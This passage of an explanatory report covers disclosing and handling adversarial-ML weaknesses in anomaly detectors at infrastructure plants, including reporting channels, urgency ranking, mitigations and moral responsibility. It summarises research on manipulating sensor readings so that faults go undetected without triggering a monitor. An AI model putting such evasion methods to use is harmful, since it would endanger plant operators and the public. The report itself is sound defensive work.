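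Their own system, also called FLARE-AI, tries to replace this form-filling with a single report that has six required fields. The finder can download the report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues designed the system mainly for general-purpose AI such as chatbots, where one jailbreak may work on many companies' models. For an infrastructure detector, wide distribution has both benefits and drawbacks. Some possible recipients are public databases, which a finder should leave out until the operator has had a chance to act.

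### The July 2026 guidance, and operators who are their own suppliers

The most recent official advice on receiving reports is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA wrote with the US National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity centres of Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The agencies address it to software manufacturers and online service providers. They recommend that these suppliers:

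- publish a policy that explains how to report a vulnerability and what a report should contain
- put contact details in a security.txt file, a small standard file on the company's website
- keep vulnerability reports separate from customer support, where staff may overlook them or reveal them by accident
- consider accepting anonymous reports
- reply to the finder within a set time, such as two to three business days
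- assess the risk, send the finder regular updates and let the finder check the fix

The agencies also tell suppliers not to assume that customers have put other protections in place. This matters for learned detectors because the easiest way for a supplier to dismiss a report is to point out that an attacker would first have to get into the plant's network. That may justify giving the report lower priority, but not closing it without asking customers how well they have protected that network.

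The guidance contains no separate advice on machine learning and hardly any for operators, but an operator that built its own detector should not ignore it. That operator is its own supplier, and even if a detector with no outside customers is not strictly a "product", nobody else can investigate a report of a weakness in it.

Such an operator should adopt nearly everything in the list above. It needs a public contact, a deadline for replying, and a person who can judge the report together with the engineers who use the detector. The contact should know how to reach the control room, since an IT help desk may not know that the detector exists. There is precedent for operators accepting such reports, since US federal agencies already have to publish a security contact for each web domain and a disclosure policy for their internet-accessible systems. But a policy limited to internet-accessible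 systems would not cover a detector deep inside a plant's network, so the operator's policy should name the detector explicitly.

The parts about CVE numbers and notices to customers mostly do not apply to an in-house detector. The agencies' advice on software that governments have built for their own use is a better model. For that software, they recommend coordinated disclosure without public notices. An operator could follow this advice for the details of its own installation and leave the finder free to publish the weakness in the method.

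The guidance also limits how a finder can test, because the agencies suggest that policies forbid outsiders from changing a system or copying, editing or deleting its data. A finder who followed such a policy could not feed altered readings to a live detector, and should not do so anyway. It is safer to divide the work as in the Korean case, where the finder worked on recorded data and the people who ran the system tried to reproduce the result.

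### What a coordinator can add

An operator or supplier that cannot run all this can ask a national centre to receive reports on its behalf, as the July 2026 guidance suggests. Finders can also report to a coordinator such as CISA, which first checks whether the vulnerability appears to be real and whether someone has already reported it, then works with the supplier to understand it. Suppliers are also less likely to ignore a national agency than an unknown doctoral student. A coordinator is especially useful when several suppliers share the same weakness, because it can tell them all at once and keep one from publishing before the others are ready.

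Coordinators have no list of who uses which algorithm either, but they can turn to sector sharing centres to reach operators. These centres pass security information to the companies in one industry. For example, WaterISAC, the centre for water utilities, circulated the July guidance one day after its publication (*CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, 2026). A warning about an academic detection method would be more unusual, but it could be sent the same way.

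### An order of contact

No official body has published an order of contact specifically for learned detectors. The order below is based on the principle that the finder should first tell whoever can reduce the risk soonest, and then whoever can find the other people affected.

| Situation | First | Next | If they do not reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator bought the detector | The supplier and, on the same day, any operator the finder knows to be exposed | The model authors, if the supplier used a published method | A national coordinator |
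| The operator built the detector | The operator | The model authors, without details of the installation | A national coordinator |
| The method is public and its operators are unknown | The model authors and a coordinator, together | Any supplier or operator they can identify, and sector sharing centres | The coordinator continues without the authors |

When the weakness is in a bought product, the finder should tell both the supplier and the operator whose detector the finder has just fooled. Only that operator can switch to its fallback, and it may want to do so long before the supplier has a better model. The finder should not write to every power company in the country, because the agencies behind the July 2026 guidance warn that an embargo with many participants is more likely to fail. The supplier knows who its other customers are and should warn them. If the same weakness affects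 several suppliers, the finder should involve a coordinator from the start.

With an in-house model, the main danger is that the report reaches the wrong person. The Korean researchers told the detector's authors, which worked because some of them were apparently KARI staff. If the authors had all been at a university, the warning could have stayed there while the detector kept running. A finder should therefore ask the operator to confirm that the report has reached someone with the authority to take the detector out of use.

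The third situation is the hardest, and a finder should first check that it applies. Papers often say where a method is in use or soon will be, as the CLMPPCA paper did in 2019, and one such sentence is enough to identify an operator to contact. If the finder still can't identify an operator, the model authors can check the result, put a warning on their code page and name anyone who has asked them for help installing the method. The coordinator can meanwhile ask sector centres whether their members use the method, without explaining how to attack it.

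Some operators will still not realise that the question applies to them. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, argues that too many organisations adopt machine learning without knowing that it has such vulnerabilities, and a company that bought its detector may not know which algorithm it uses. Those operators will get their first warning from the paper that reports the weakness, at the same time as its other readers.

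## What can an operator do about a weakness that has no complete fix?

An operator that learns of a weakness in its detector often can't wait for a patch, because there may never be one, and its staff still have to decide whether to believe the next alarm. CERT/CC's *Deployer Vulnerability Response Process* lists the usual steps for ordinary software: learn of the vulnerability, rank its urgency, test the solution, plan the deployment, carry out the plan and keep monitoring. These steps also suit a learned detector, except that the operator usually has to choose among several partial solutions.

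### From the inbox to the control room

The operator should first reply to the finder and name the person handling the report, without waiting for the engineers to agree that the finder is right. The reply should also ask for the altered data, the version of the model that the finder tested and the alarm threshold.

The engineers then try to reproduce the result on a copy of the detector, away from live equipment. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to test first on systems built for testing, then on realistic non-production systems that include real hardware. They also warn against exposing production data in test environments. But a test on invented data would reveal little about the plant, so a protected copy of recorded data is a reasonable compromise.

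The engineers should test the altered data on the operator's current model, using the operator's own threshold, to find out whether the data cause false alarms, missed anomalies or both. If the attack fails, they should not close the report right away, because the finder may have prepared the data for an earlier model and a version adapted to the current one might still work.

Next, the operator has to find out what depends on the detector. Spring and colleagues expected staff would have to trace vulnerable algorithms mostly by hand and annotate their equipment records. CISA and its partners ask operators to keep an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them. For a pump detector, the inventory might include the alarm screen, the maintenance scheduling software and a controller that stops the pump automatically.

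An inventory won't show how much people depend on the detector. If the night shift stopped walking past the pumps after the detector was installed, the operator has lost a check that its records may still list.

### Ranking the urgency

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a method for deciding how quickly to act on a vulnerability. The operator answers a few questions and looks up the priority in a table instead of calculating a severity score. Spring and colleagues thought SSVC would be easier to adapt to machine learning than CVSS, the scale on which gradient descent scored 10.0, though Spring had helped devise SSVC.

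CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* is the version for operators. The last column of the table below applies it to a hypothetical pump detector on a restricted plant network.

| Question | Possible answers | Pump detector |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the vulnerability? | No evidence and no public method; public method; active exploitation | Public method |
| How exposed is the system? | Small; controlled; open | Controlled |
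| Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack? | No; yes | No |
| How badly could it affect safety and the operator's mission? | Low; medium; high; very high | High |

There are four possible priorities. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means acting during regular maintenance. "Out-of-cycle" means acting at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary, and "immediate" means putting all resources into the problem, even if normal operations have to pause. The pump detector's priority is "scheduled", but reliable evidence of real attacks would raise it to "out-of-cycle".

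The pump detector would still be "scheduled" if nobody had published an attack method, or if the possible harm were medium or very high instead of high. For a detector behind reasonable network protection, the table gives nearly the same answer until somebody attacks it.

An attack on a learned detector can be hard to recognize because it can look like an ordinary false alarm or a period when nothing happened. "No evidence of active exploitation" is therefore less reassuring for a detector than for a web server, where an intruder may leave traces that investigators know how to find.

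SSVC also assumes that the operator will normally apply a patch. When there is no patch, CERT/CC says the operator should either mitigate the vulnerability, if necessary by shutting down a service, or accept the risk. But the table ranks only how quickly to act and does not help the operator choose between those options. It also leaves out the harm from losing the detector. CERT/CC's general response process lists side effects among the things to consider, so an operator should add this harm to the assessment.

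The question about harm is also hard to answer, because it depends on the rest of the plant. When a detector is misled, somebody is hurt only if a pipe fails while the detector raises no alarm and nothing else catches the fault.

A newer US scheme fits even less well. In June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix vulnerabilities. It does not bind private operators, but CISA "strongly encouraged" owners of critical infrastructure to adopt its actions, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications specialists.

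CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadlines, which range from three days to the next major upgrade or rebuild. A weakness gets the slowest deadline if it is not on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, the system cannot be reached from public networks and an attacker cannot automate the attack. Most weaknesses in detectors deep inside a plant would get that deadline, even if an attacker could gain total control of the software.

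Being on CISA's list would shorten the deadline to 14 days or less. But the list identifies vulnerabilities by CVE number, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains, and a detector that an operator built for itself will probably never have one. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that models should almost never receive CVE numbers, since machine learning as a whole is susceptible to such attacks. This is a fair point about numbering, but it could leave a detector under attack in the slowest group because it has no CVE number. An operator that borrows the scheme should treat a confirmed attack on its detector as if it were on the list.

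### The available measures

The operator can combine most of the measures below, and usually should.

| Measure | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the sensor data path | Makes it harder to alter readings at all | Old equipment may not support it, and a compromised sensor can send false readings from the start |
| Add independent checks | Exposes readings that disagree with another source | The second source must not share the same path |
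| Retrain for robustness | Makes small changes less effective | May reduce accuracy, and larger changes can still work |
| Require human confirmation | Stops a false alarm from causing a shutdown | Nobody confirms an alarm that never sounds |
| Switch the detector off | Removes the weakness | Removes the detector's benefits too |

Protecting the data path is usually the best place to start, because it helps everything that uses the readings, including fixed limits and control-room screens. The ordinary tools are access controls, separated networks and digital signatures, which let the receiver check that nobody has changed the data since the sender signed it. Many plants still have equipment too old to support digital signatures.

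CISA and its partners also recommend sending data out of the plant network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. Operators should do this because it stops an intruder from using the AI system as a route into the plant, but it doesn't help if someone alters the readings before they leave the plant network.

Recent experiments give some support to the case for independent checks. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, used recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. One of their detectors caught 82.8% of random corruptions to a single channel. They then supposed that an intruder controlled one to four channels and wanted to mislead a second model that judged the condition of a component, such as the cooler. In 64.7% of the combinations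 they examined, some small change could mislead the second model without triggering the detector.

If a supplier says its detector catches most corrupted data, the operator still knows little about how well it detects deliberate attacks. An attacker will look for the blind spots that random errors rarely hit.

In a second dataset, on crop yields, Chebolu and colleagues found that a simple detector had harmful blind spots for 6 of the 31 possible combinations of data sources. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced this to two, and adding a check on the area planted removed the rest. They also proved that, for small changes, an additional independent check never makes a manipulation less visible. The principle should carry over to a pumping station, although crop statistics are very different and the result assumes that nobody has tampered with the extra checks.

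For the pump, an independent check could be a mechanical gauge that somebody reads once a shift, or a flow meter on a separate line. Two electronic sensors that send readings through the same gateway are not independent if the intruder has compromised it.

Few operators can check every sensor. Chebolu and colleagues ranked combinations of channels by how little evidence an attacker would leave, and tested the worst first. In ten tests, they found a median of four real failures, compared with two when they started with the cases closest to the alarm threshold and none when they tested in random order. A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each channel affected the second model, worked about as well, so an operator without a research team could reasonably start with that.

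Human confirmation works well against false alarms. If an engineer has to look at the pump before anyone stops it, an attacker can waste the engineer's time but can't easily shut down the waterworks. Confirmation fails against missed anomalies unless people also check when the detector is silent. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), recommend auditing a random sample of a model's outputs, which also gives an upper bound on how common attacks are. If 300 randomly chosen outputs contain no sign of tampering, and the auditors would have recognised it, the true rate is probably below 1%. This bound is useful for a spam filter but less so for a power plant, where a single attack could be the only one in ten years.

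### Does retraining help?

When operators talk about retraining, they can mean ordinary retraining, which fits the model to fresh data, or robust training, which prepares it for attack. Robust training typically adds altered examples, labeled with the right answers, to the training data.

Ordinary retraining may help a little, because an attack takes time to prepare and the model may have changed before the attack is ready. Raff and colleagues suggest that even quarterly retraining makes attacks harder in this way. They cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with complete knowledge.

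The results from the hydraulic rig are less encouraging. With full knowledge of the models, the attack had a median harm score of 0.155. When Chebolu and colleagues prepared it on stand-in models of the same design, some of which were trained on only a tenth of the data, the medians ranged from 0.058 to 0.156. At best, then, the attack was as harmful as it was with full knowledge. To an attacker, a retrained detector is much like a stand-in, with the same design but different learned parameters. The Korean results fit this pattern, since attacks prepared on a much simpler model still raised CLMPPCA's errors many times over. Routine retraining is worth doing to correct for drift, but an operator should not record it as a fix for this weakness.

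Robust training addresses the weakness more directly, but Raff and colleagues report that it can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as normal training. That may still be practical for a small detector. The greater problem is that robust training reduces accuracy, and they offer a simple way to weigh this loss.

Let *A* be the accuracy of the normal model, *p* the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost through robust training. Suppose that every attack fools the normal model, that attacks never fool the robust one (it makes only its usual mistakes), and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are equally good when

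*z* = *A* × *p*

With a 95% accurate model and attacks in 1% of inputs, robust training is worthwhile only if accuracy stays above 94.05%. Infrastructure detectors presumably face attacks far less often. If one reading in 100,000 were an attack, robust training would be worthwhile only if it lowered accuracy by less than about 0.001 percentage points. Even if each successful attack did 20 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit would be about 0.02 percentage points, and hardly anyone can measure a detector's accuracy that precisely.

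Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models. They make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for targets that offer attackers a high reward, and for companies whose models other organisations build into their own products. Many infrastructure operators belong to at least one of these groups. Raff and colleagues advise organisations in these groups to assess which models are most at risk, use knowledge of the specific problem to make those models more robust, and change the surrounding process. The likelihoods behind this argument are largely the researchers' own judgement, and none of their eight case studies involves a plant or a satellite.

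Researchers usually make models robust against changes up to some fixed size, because this is easier to analyse, but even better training cannot stop an attacker from making larger changes. Spring and colleagues point out that computer permissions tend to be all or nothing, and that someone who can change a file a little can usually change it a lot. A detector that withstands changes of a tenth of a standard deviation may still fail when the attacker doubles them. Larger changes are easier to catch with a second gauge or an experienced engineer, so robust training is most useful to an operator that already has those checks.

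Much of the progress has been in image recognition, where Raff and colleagues consider general-purpose defences reasonably effective. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that other researchers had quickly shown that most advice on defending such models was inadequate. An operator should therefore ask somebody to try to defeat the retrained detector on the operator's own data, and should also count the false alarms.

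### Preparing before a report arrives

Most of these measures are much easier if the operator arranges them in advance. Several recommendations in the voluntary December 2025 guidance amount to preparations for having to stop trusting the AI.

CISA and its partners ask operators to agree on the roles of senior managers, plant engineers, security staff and suppliers, partly to avoid confusion about responsibility after an incident. For a detector, the most important role belongs to whoever can take it out of service at any hour. If that decision needs a committee, the operator can't realistically make it at short notice.

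The agencies also tell operators to negotiate contract terms with suppliers. In addition to making the usual vulnerability reports, a supplier should disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would cover a detector that fails every cold morning, even if no attack is involved. The contract should also state when the operator can disable AI features, and leave that control with the operator. Otherwise a company might be unable to switch off the detector without also losing the pump's control software.

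Operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum safe level of AI performance. The agencies let each operator choose the numbers. A waterworks might decide to return to fixed limits after five alarms in one day that staff cannot confirm. But an attacker who can cause false alarms can also trigger that return, so the fallback has to be good enough to rely on during an attack.

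Finally, the agencies want existing safety and incident procedures to include plans for bypassing or replacing the AI. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to work without it. Yet they also suggest that an operator can move from fixed safety thresholds to anomaly detection as it gains experience. An operator that does this should keep the old limits running and practise using them, because a fallback that nobody has used for three years may not work when it is needed.

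### Keep the detector or switch it off?

Switching the detector off is the only complete fix on the list, and KARI's developers chose it for the time being. Whether this is sensible depends on what the detector does when nobody is attacking it.

Suppose a plant has four faults a year. The detector catches 80% of them and the fallback catches 50%. Each missed fault causes a loss of 1 unit, which could be a day's output. An attack that exploits the detector causes a further loss of 20 units. Let *q* be the chance of such an attack in a given year.

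- With the detector on, the plant misses 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 faults a year, so the expected cost is 0.8 + 20*q*.
- With the detector off, it misses 4 × 0.5 = 2 faults a year, so the expected cost is 2.

Switching off is worthwhile only if 0.8 + 20*q* is greater than 2, so *q* must exceed 0.06, or 6% a year. At a lower risk, the operator loses more from the extra missed faults than it gains by avoiding attacks.

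The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Switching off pays if the yearly chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| The fallback catches 70% of faults | 2% |
| The detector catches only 60% in service | 2% |
| The plant has ten faults a year | 15% |
| An attack costs 100 units more | 1.2% |
| An attack costs 5 units more | 24% |

The chance of attack is the hardest input to estimate, because attacks of this kind are rare in public records and operators may not recognise or report the ones that happen. An operator can say whether 6% seems far too high or plausible for its plant, but it can't reliably distinguish 3% from 6%.

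The cost of an attack is nearly as difficult to estimate. It includes only harm that the intruder could not have caused with the detector off. If the intruder has easier ways to damage the plant, the figure could be far below 20. It will be higher where the detector is the main safeguard against a hidden fault causing an explosion.

The two catch rates are often no easier to estimate. A supplier's figure may come from a public dataset, and few operators have tested their fallback on past faults. Testing it on old records takes little effort and would improve the estimate more than further discussion of attackers. The example also leaves out ordinary false alarms. If these waste hours of staff time every week, the detector is less useful than its catch rate suggests, and the case for switching it off is stronger.

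Switching the detector off for one month adds about 0.1 units of loss from missed faults, so it is worth doing if the chance of an attack during that month is above 0.5%. An operator might well leave it on while attacks are unlikely, then turn it off for a few weeks after someone publishes a working attack, while installing better checks.

The best choice is often to keep the detector and run the fallback alongside it. If fixed limits and a second gauge reduce the additional cost of an attack from 20 units to 5, the break-even chance rises to 24%, and the plant still catches 80% of faults.

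The decision should also depend on the type of weakness. If the attack causes constant false alarms, an operator can leave the detector on and switch to the fallback when the alarms start. That would have been defensible for a weakness like the one in the Korean detector. If the attack hides faults, the operator has to decide beforehand whether to trust the detector when it raises no alarm. The case for switching it off is then much stronger, particularly if staff skip inspections when there is no alarm.

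### Telling others and recording the decision

Once the engineers have confirmed the weakness, the operator should send the test results to the supplier, if there is one, and alert other users of the method through the sector's information-sharing centre. Some operators also face legal deadlines for reporting.

The operator should write down what it tested, which measures it considered, who made the decision and what would change it. If it keeps the detector, it should also record the estimates behind that choice, even rough ones, and a date for reviewing them. Spring and colleagues expected that owners would often have to decide whether a vulnerable system provides enough value to justify the risk. That is a legitimate decision, but if a report goes unanswered for a year, the detector stays in use without anyone having made it.

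The engineers should also keep the finder's altered data with the record and repeat the test after each significant change. CERT/CC warns that updates and rollbacks can bring back a vulnerability that an operator has already fixed, and a detector that gets a new model every few days has many chances for this to happen.

### Do operators act on warnings?

Many operators don't act on a warning, at least when it comes from a stranger. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of organisations about security problems in their networks, including industrial control systems exposed to the internet. They varied the recipient and the amount of detail, and compared the results with a control group that received no warning. Detailed messages sent directly to the organisation's contacts worked best, and led an additional 11% of contacts to address the problem.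 Most still took no action, and those who did often fixed only part of the problem. Reminders made no difference.

Those problems had known remedies, such as taking a device off the public internet. An operator with a vulnerable detector has a harder job, and may not have anyone to do it. Raff and colleagues cite a survey of 28 companies in which only 6 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. But a personal report about the operator's own detector, with a test the operator's engineers can repeat, should be more persuasive than one of thousands of similar emails.

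The 2016 results support writing directly to the operator as well as to any coordinator, with enough detail for the operator's engineers to act. A finder should also suggest something the engineers can do that week, such as turning the old fixed limits back on or sending someone to read the gauge.

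## Who is morally responsible once the operator has been told?

An operator whose detector misses a fault during an attack can fairly say that it didn't know about the weakness, unless it had been warned. A warned operator bears some responsibility for what happens next, but not necessarily all of it, because it may not have been able to do much and other people may still have duties of their own. Legal liability is a separate question.

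### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes them as a control condition (the person acted freely enough) and an epistemic condition (the person was sufficiently aware of what they were doing). In its main example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. John is plausibly to blame only if he was aware of four things: what the button does, what makes pressing it wrong, what might happen to Mary, and that he could leave the button alone. Some philosophers dispute the last of these.

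Before a report, the operator knows that it relies on the pump detector but not that an intruder could silence the detector. A good report explains the weakness and what could follow from it. If the finder also suggests turning the old fixed limits back on, the operator knows about an alternative.

The operator can be responsible without being certain that the report is right. The encyclopedia retells the story of Dorfman, who buys arsenic from a chemist known to be a liar and poisons his wife with it. He had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he didn't strictly know that the powder was arsenic, but that hardly makes him less to blame. Some philosophers add that being aware of a real risk can be enough for blame. An operator with a plausible report therefore can't excuse itself by saying that its engineers never confirmed the result, especially if it never asked them to try.

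Philosophers also disagree about how precisely an operator must have foreseen an accident to be responsible for it. On a strict view, the operator must have believed that this kind of accident, such as a burst water main, could happen. On a looser view, it is enough to have believed that somebody might be harmed. The looser view suits organisations better. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that it is enough if an oil executive should have known that a drilling crew's lapse was of a likely kind, even if the executive did not foresee that particular lapse.

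A report adds much less to the operator's control. It may reveal an option that the operator had overlooked, but it doesn't provide extra staff, a second gauge or access to the supplier's model. Thompson argues that when officials in this position say they had no choice, as they often do, they usually mean that they had only bad choices, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for choosing, but a fair judgement has to start from the options he realistically had. A waterworks might have to choose between relying on a monitor that an intruder can mislead and paying someone to check the pumps every night.

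### Causing, preventing and answering

People use "responsible" in at least three senses. It can mean that somebody caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it, or owes others an explanation afterwards. The same person is often responsible in all three senses, but not always.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, separates being answerable for a harm from being at fault for it, using a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. He caused the death, though he had fulfilled his duty to guard against accidents. Kiener thinks the driver still owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. On this view, people are answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

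Others reject this view, including the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that the driver is not answerable because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Kiener's view has a practical advantage for infrastructure. A town that has lost its water can ask the operator for an explanation without first proving that anyone was careless, and the explanation may show whether anyone was.

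Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, add that public bodies owe explanations to citizens as well as to the people they harm. They worry that AI shifts decisions towards technical specialists, often in private companies, whose work is harder for the public to examine. A city waterworks that bought its detector could easily owe the public an explanation that only its supplier can give in full.

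### Does a warning transfer responsibility to the operator?

The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. The operator now knows about the weakness.
2. It can do something about it.
3. It chose to rely on the detector.
4. Therefore, if the weakness later leads to harm, the harm is the operator's responsibility.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes a similar transfer of responsibility for ordinary machines. A manual specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who runs the machine accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. A vulnerability report is like a late addition to the manual, warning of a defect. An operator who keeps using the monitor after reading the report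 accepts some of the risk, but whoever built the monitor is still responsible for the defect.

**Does the operator know?** An operator is an organisation whose staff don't all know the same things. The report may never get past the IT help desk, or it may reach the plant manager as ten pages of equations with no mention of pumps. In either case, nobody who could act has understood the warning, and the finder may share the blame for that. But even a manager who understands only that the pump monitor "can be fooled" knows enough to ask what that means, and should do so.

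An engineer might also read the report in March and have forgotten it by June, when the attack comes. Some philosophers judge responsibility only by what a person is consciously thinking at the time, which would excuse the engineer. Others point to a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. Most people would blame the babysitter, and the engineer's case is similar.

An operator can't retrain or even inspect a model that the supplier runs on its own servers or keeps locked. Even with full access, the operator may find no complete fix, and Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that organisations may then be more likely to leave systems with known weaknesses running. The operator often can't remove the weakness, but it can usually do something to limit the harm, and its responsibility should extend only to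 what it can do. Matthias illustrates the general point with a technician who steers a Mars vehicle by radio, in a sandstorm and with a 20-minute delay, and who is not responsible if the vehicle falls into a hole.

Sometimes the operator is responsible for its own lack of control. An operator that could have negotiated the right to switch off the detector, as CISA and its partner agencies advise, has a weak excuse if it never asked. A small utility with only one possible supplier has a better excuse.

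The operator chose to rely on the detector before the report, probably on the strength of what the supplier had told it. That choice can't make it responsible for a weakness that nobody had disclosed. The relevant choice is its decision to continue relying on the detector after the warning. The operator has barely had time to make that decision a day later, but after six months of silence it has in effect decided to continue.

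Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the operator is responsible, not that everyone else has stopped being responsible. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denies that responsibility is like a pie, where each additional person makes the slices smaller. If two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed the victim, each is fully responsible for the death. Likewise, a supplier that could provide a better model still has to do so after the operator has been warned. An attacker deserves most of the blame for an attack, but that doesn't excuse an operator whose job included guarding against attackers.

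The transfer argument is therefore too strong. A report makes the operator responsible for the measures within its power but does not change the supplier's duties. Only the finder transfers any responsibility, because the finder has largely fulfilled the duty to warn once a clear report has reached someone who can act on it.

### The problem of many hands

In a large organisation, so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it can be difficult to hold any of them responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Suppose a manager bought the detector, an engineer set its threshold, a help-desk worker filed the report as spam and a supervisor cancelled the nightly walk past the pumps. Then an intruder hides a fault and a main bursts. Each of the four can truthfully say that their part would have done no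 harm by itself.

Thompson argues for pursuing individual responsibility further than organisations usually do. In his 2017 essay he rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excused one person it would excuse everyone, and nobody would be responsible. He also recommends describing the failure more precisely. It may be fairly easy to find out who left the report unanswered for four months, even if it is impossible to say who caused the flood.

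He concedes that this approach has a limit, because the individual mistakes may be far smaller than the harm they add up to. His remedy is to appoint people in advance to find faults in how the organisation works and get them corrected, so that everyone knows whom to blame if this is neglected. These people need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine. The engineer who chose the detector probably understands it best, but also has the most to lose by admitting that it is weak, so somebody else should review the decision to keep it. The reviewer also needs enough authority to get faults corrected, or they will be blamed for faults they had no power to fix.

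The December 2025 guidance correctly states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", but that statement doesn't identify which humans. If the operator and its suppliers haven't agreed who is responsible before a report arrives, each can reasonably assume that another is dealing with it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias worried about a deeper problem, in which nobody is at fault because nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since delivery. Matthias argues that it is unjust to blame people for machines they could not sufficiently control. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which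 he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

A detector that engineers retrain every few days is a little like Matthias's lift, since nobody can list every input that would fool it. But his argument depends on unpredictability, and a vulnerability report removes much of it. Once a finder has shown that small changes to the readings can stop the detector from raising an alarm, a missed anomaly is foreseeable, even if nobody can guess which readings an attacker will alter. Matthias also assumes that society can't do without learning machines, but a plant with a decent fallback can run without this detector for a while. A responsibility gap is therefore more plausible before the report than after it. Even before the report, a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers properly, as Matthias allows.

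Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that bureaucracies and companies can create responsibility gaps without learning machines, and that Matthias looked only at blame. When nobody is to blame, somebody may still owe an explanation or have a duty to prevent the next accident. They are just as critical of people who dismiss the problem.

Kiener argues that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. Engineers, testers, regulators and users may all have contributed to an accident that they had a duty to guard against. It is impractical to demand answers from all of them and arbitrary to pick out a few. He suggests that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. For infrastructure, it makes sense to begin with the operator, because the public knows who the operator is and the operator can find out which supplier and model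 were involved.

### Can an operator avoid responsibility by not finding out?

If knowledge brings responsibility, an operator might prefer not to know. It could refuse outside reports or avoid testing its detector. Thompson gives the usual answer that ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

The encyclopedia discusses "benighting acts", which are acts or omissions that leave a person ignorant of something that matters later. For example, John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet without reading it. An operator might similarly delete the finder's email unread, or cancel a test because the result would have to go on file.

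Philosophers disagree about when such ignorance is culpable. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views. Volitionists say that people are culpable only if they were aware that they should have informed themselves better. So John is excused if he didn't know that he ought to read the booklet, unless he was culpable for not knowing that. That ignorance is judged in the same way, as is any ignorance behind it, so he is culpable only if the chain starts with something he knew was wrong. Few cases may start that way, so volitionism would excuse much ordinary wrongdoing, and most philosophers think the argument goes wrong somewhere. Attributionists say instead that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

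Volitionists and attributionists would both condemn an operator that cancels a test because it fears the result, since somebody there understood what the test was for. A volitionist would excuse an operator that never imagined anyone could attack its monitor, while an attributionist would ask whether it failed to think about attacks because it didn't care. Not having imagined an attack was a fairly good excuse for a small waterworks in 2019, but it is a poor one for a national grid operator in 2026, because CISA and its partners have since warned infrastructure operators that attackers can manipulate AI systems into producing wrong results.

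An operator can refuse or postpone a test without being deliberately ignorant. It may forbid strangers to test live equipment, or postpone its own test because the engineers are dealing with a flood. It should still read the report and set a new date for any test it postpones.

It is less clear whether refusing to look at a report is as bad as knowing about a weakness and doing nothing. An operator that would have acted on the report seems less blameworthy than one that would have ignored it. But there is a good practical reason to treat refusal and inaction alike, since outsiders can rarely tell which kind of operator they are dealing with, and leniency would reward operators for refusing to look.

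### Four cases

The table shows what each party would be morally responsible for in four situations, assuming the operator bought the detector from a supplier that used a published method.

| What happens | Finder | Model authors | Supplier | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator does nothing, and an attacker hides a fault | Whether the report was clear and reached the right person | Whether they warned other known users | Whether it offered a better model or a workaround | Continuing to rely on the detector without protection |
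| The operator switches off, and a real fault goes unnoticed | Whether the report exaggerated the danger | Whether they described the weakness accurately | Whether it could have offered something less drastic | The quality of the fallback and the reasons for switching |
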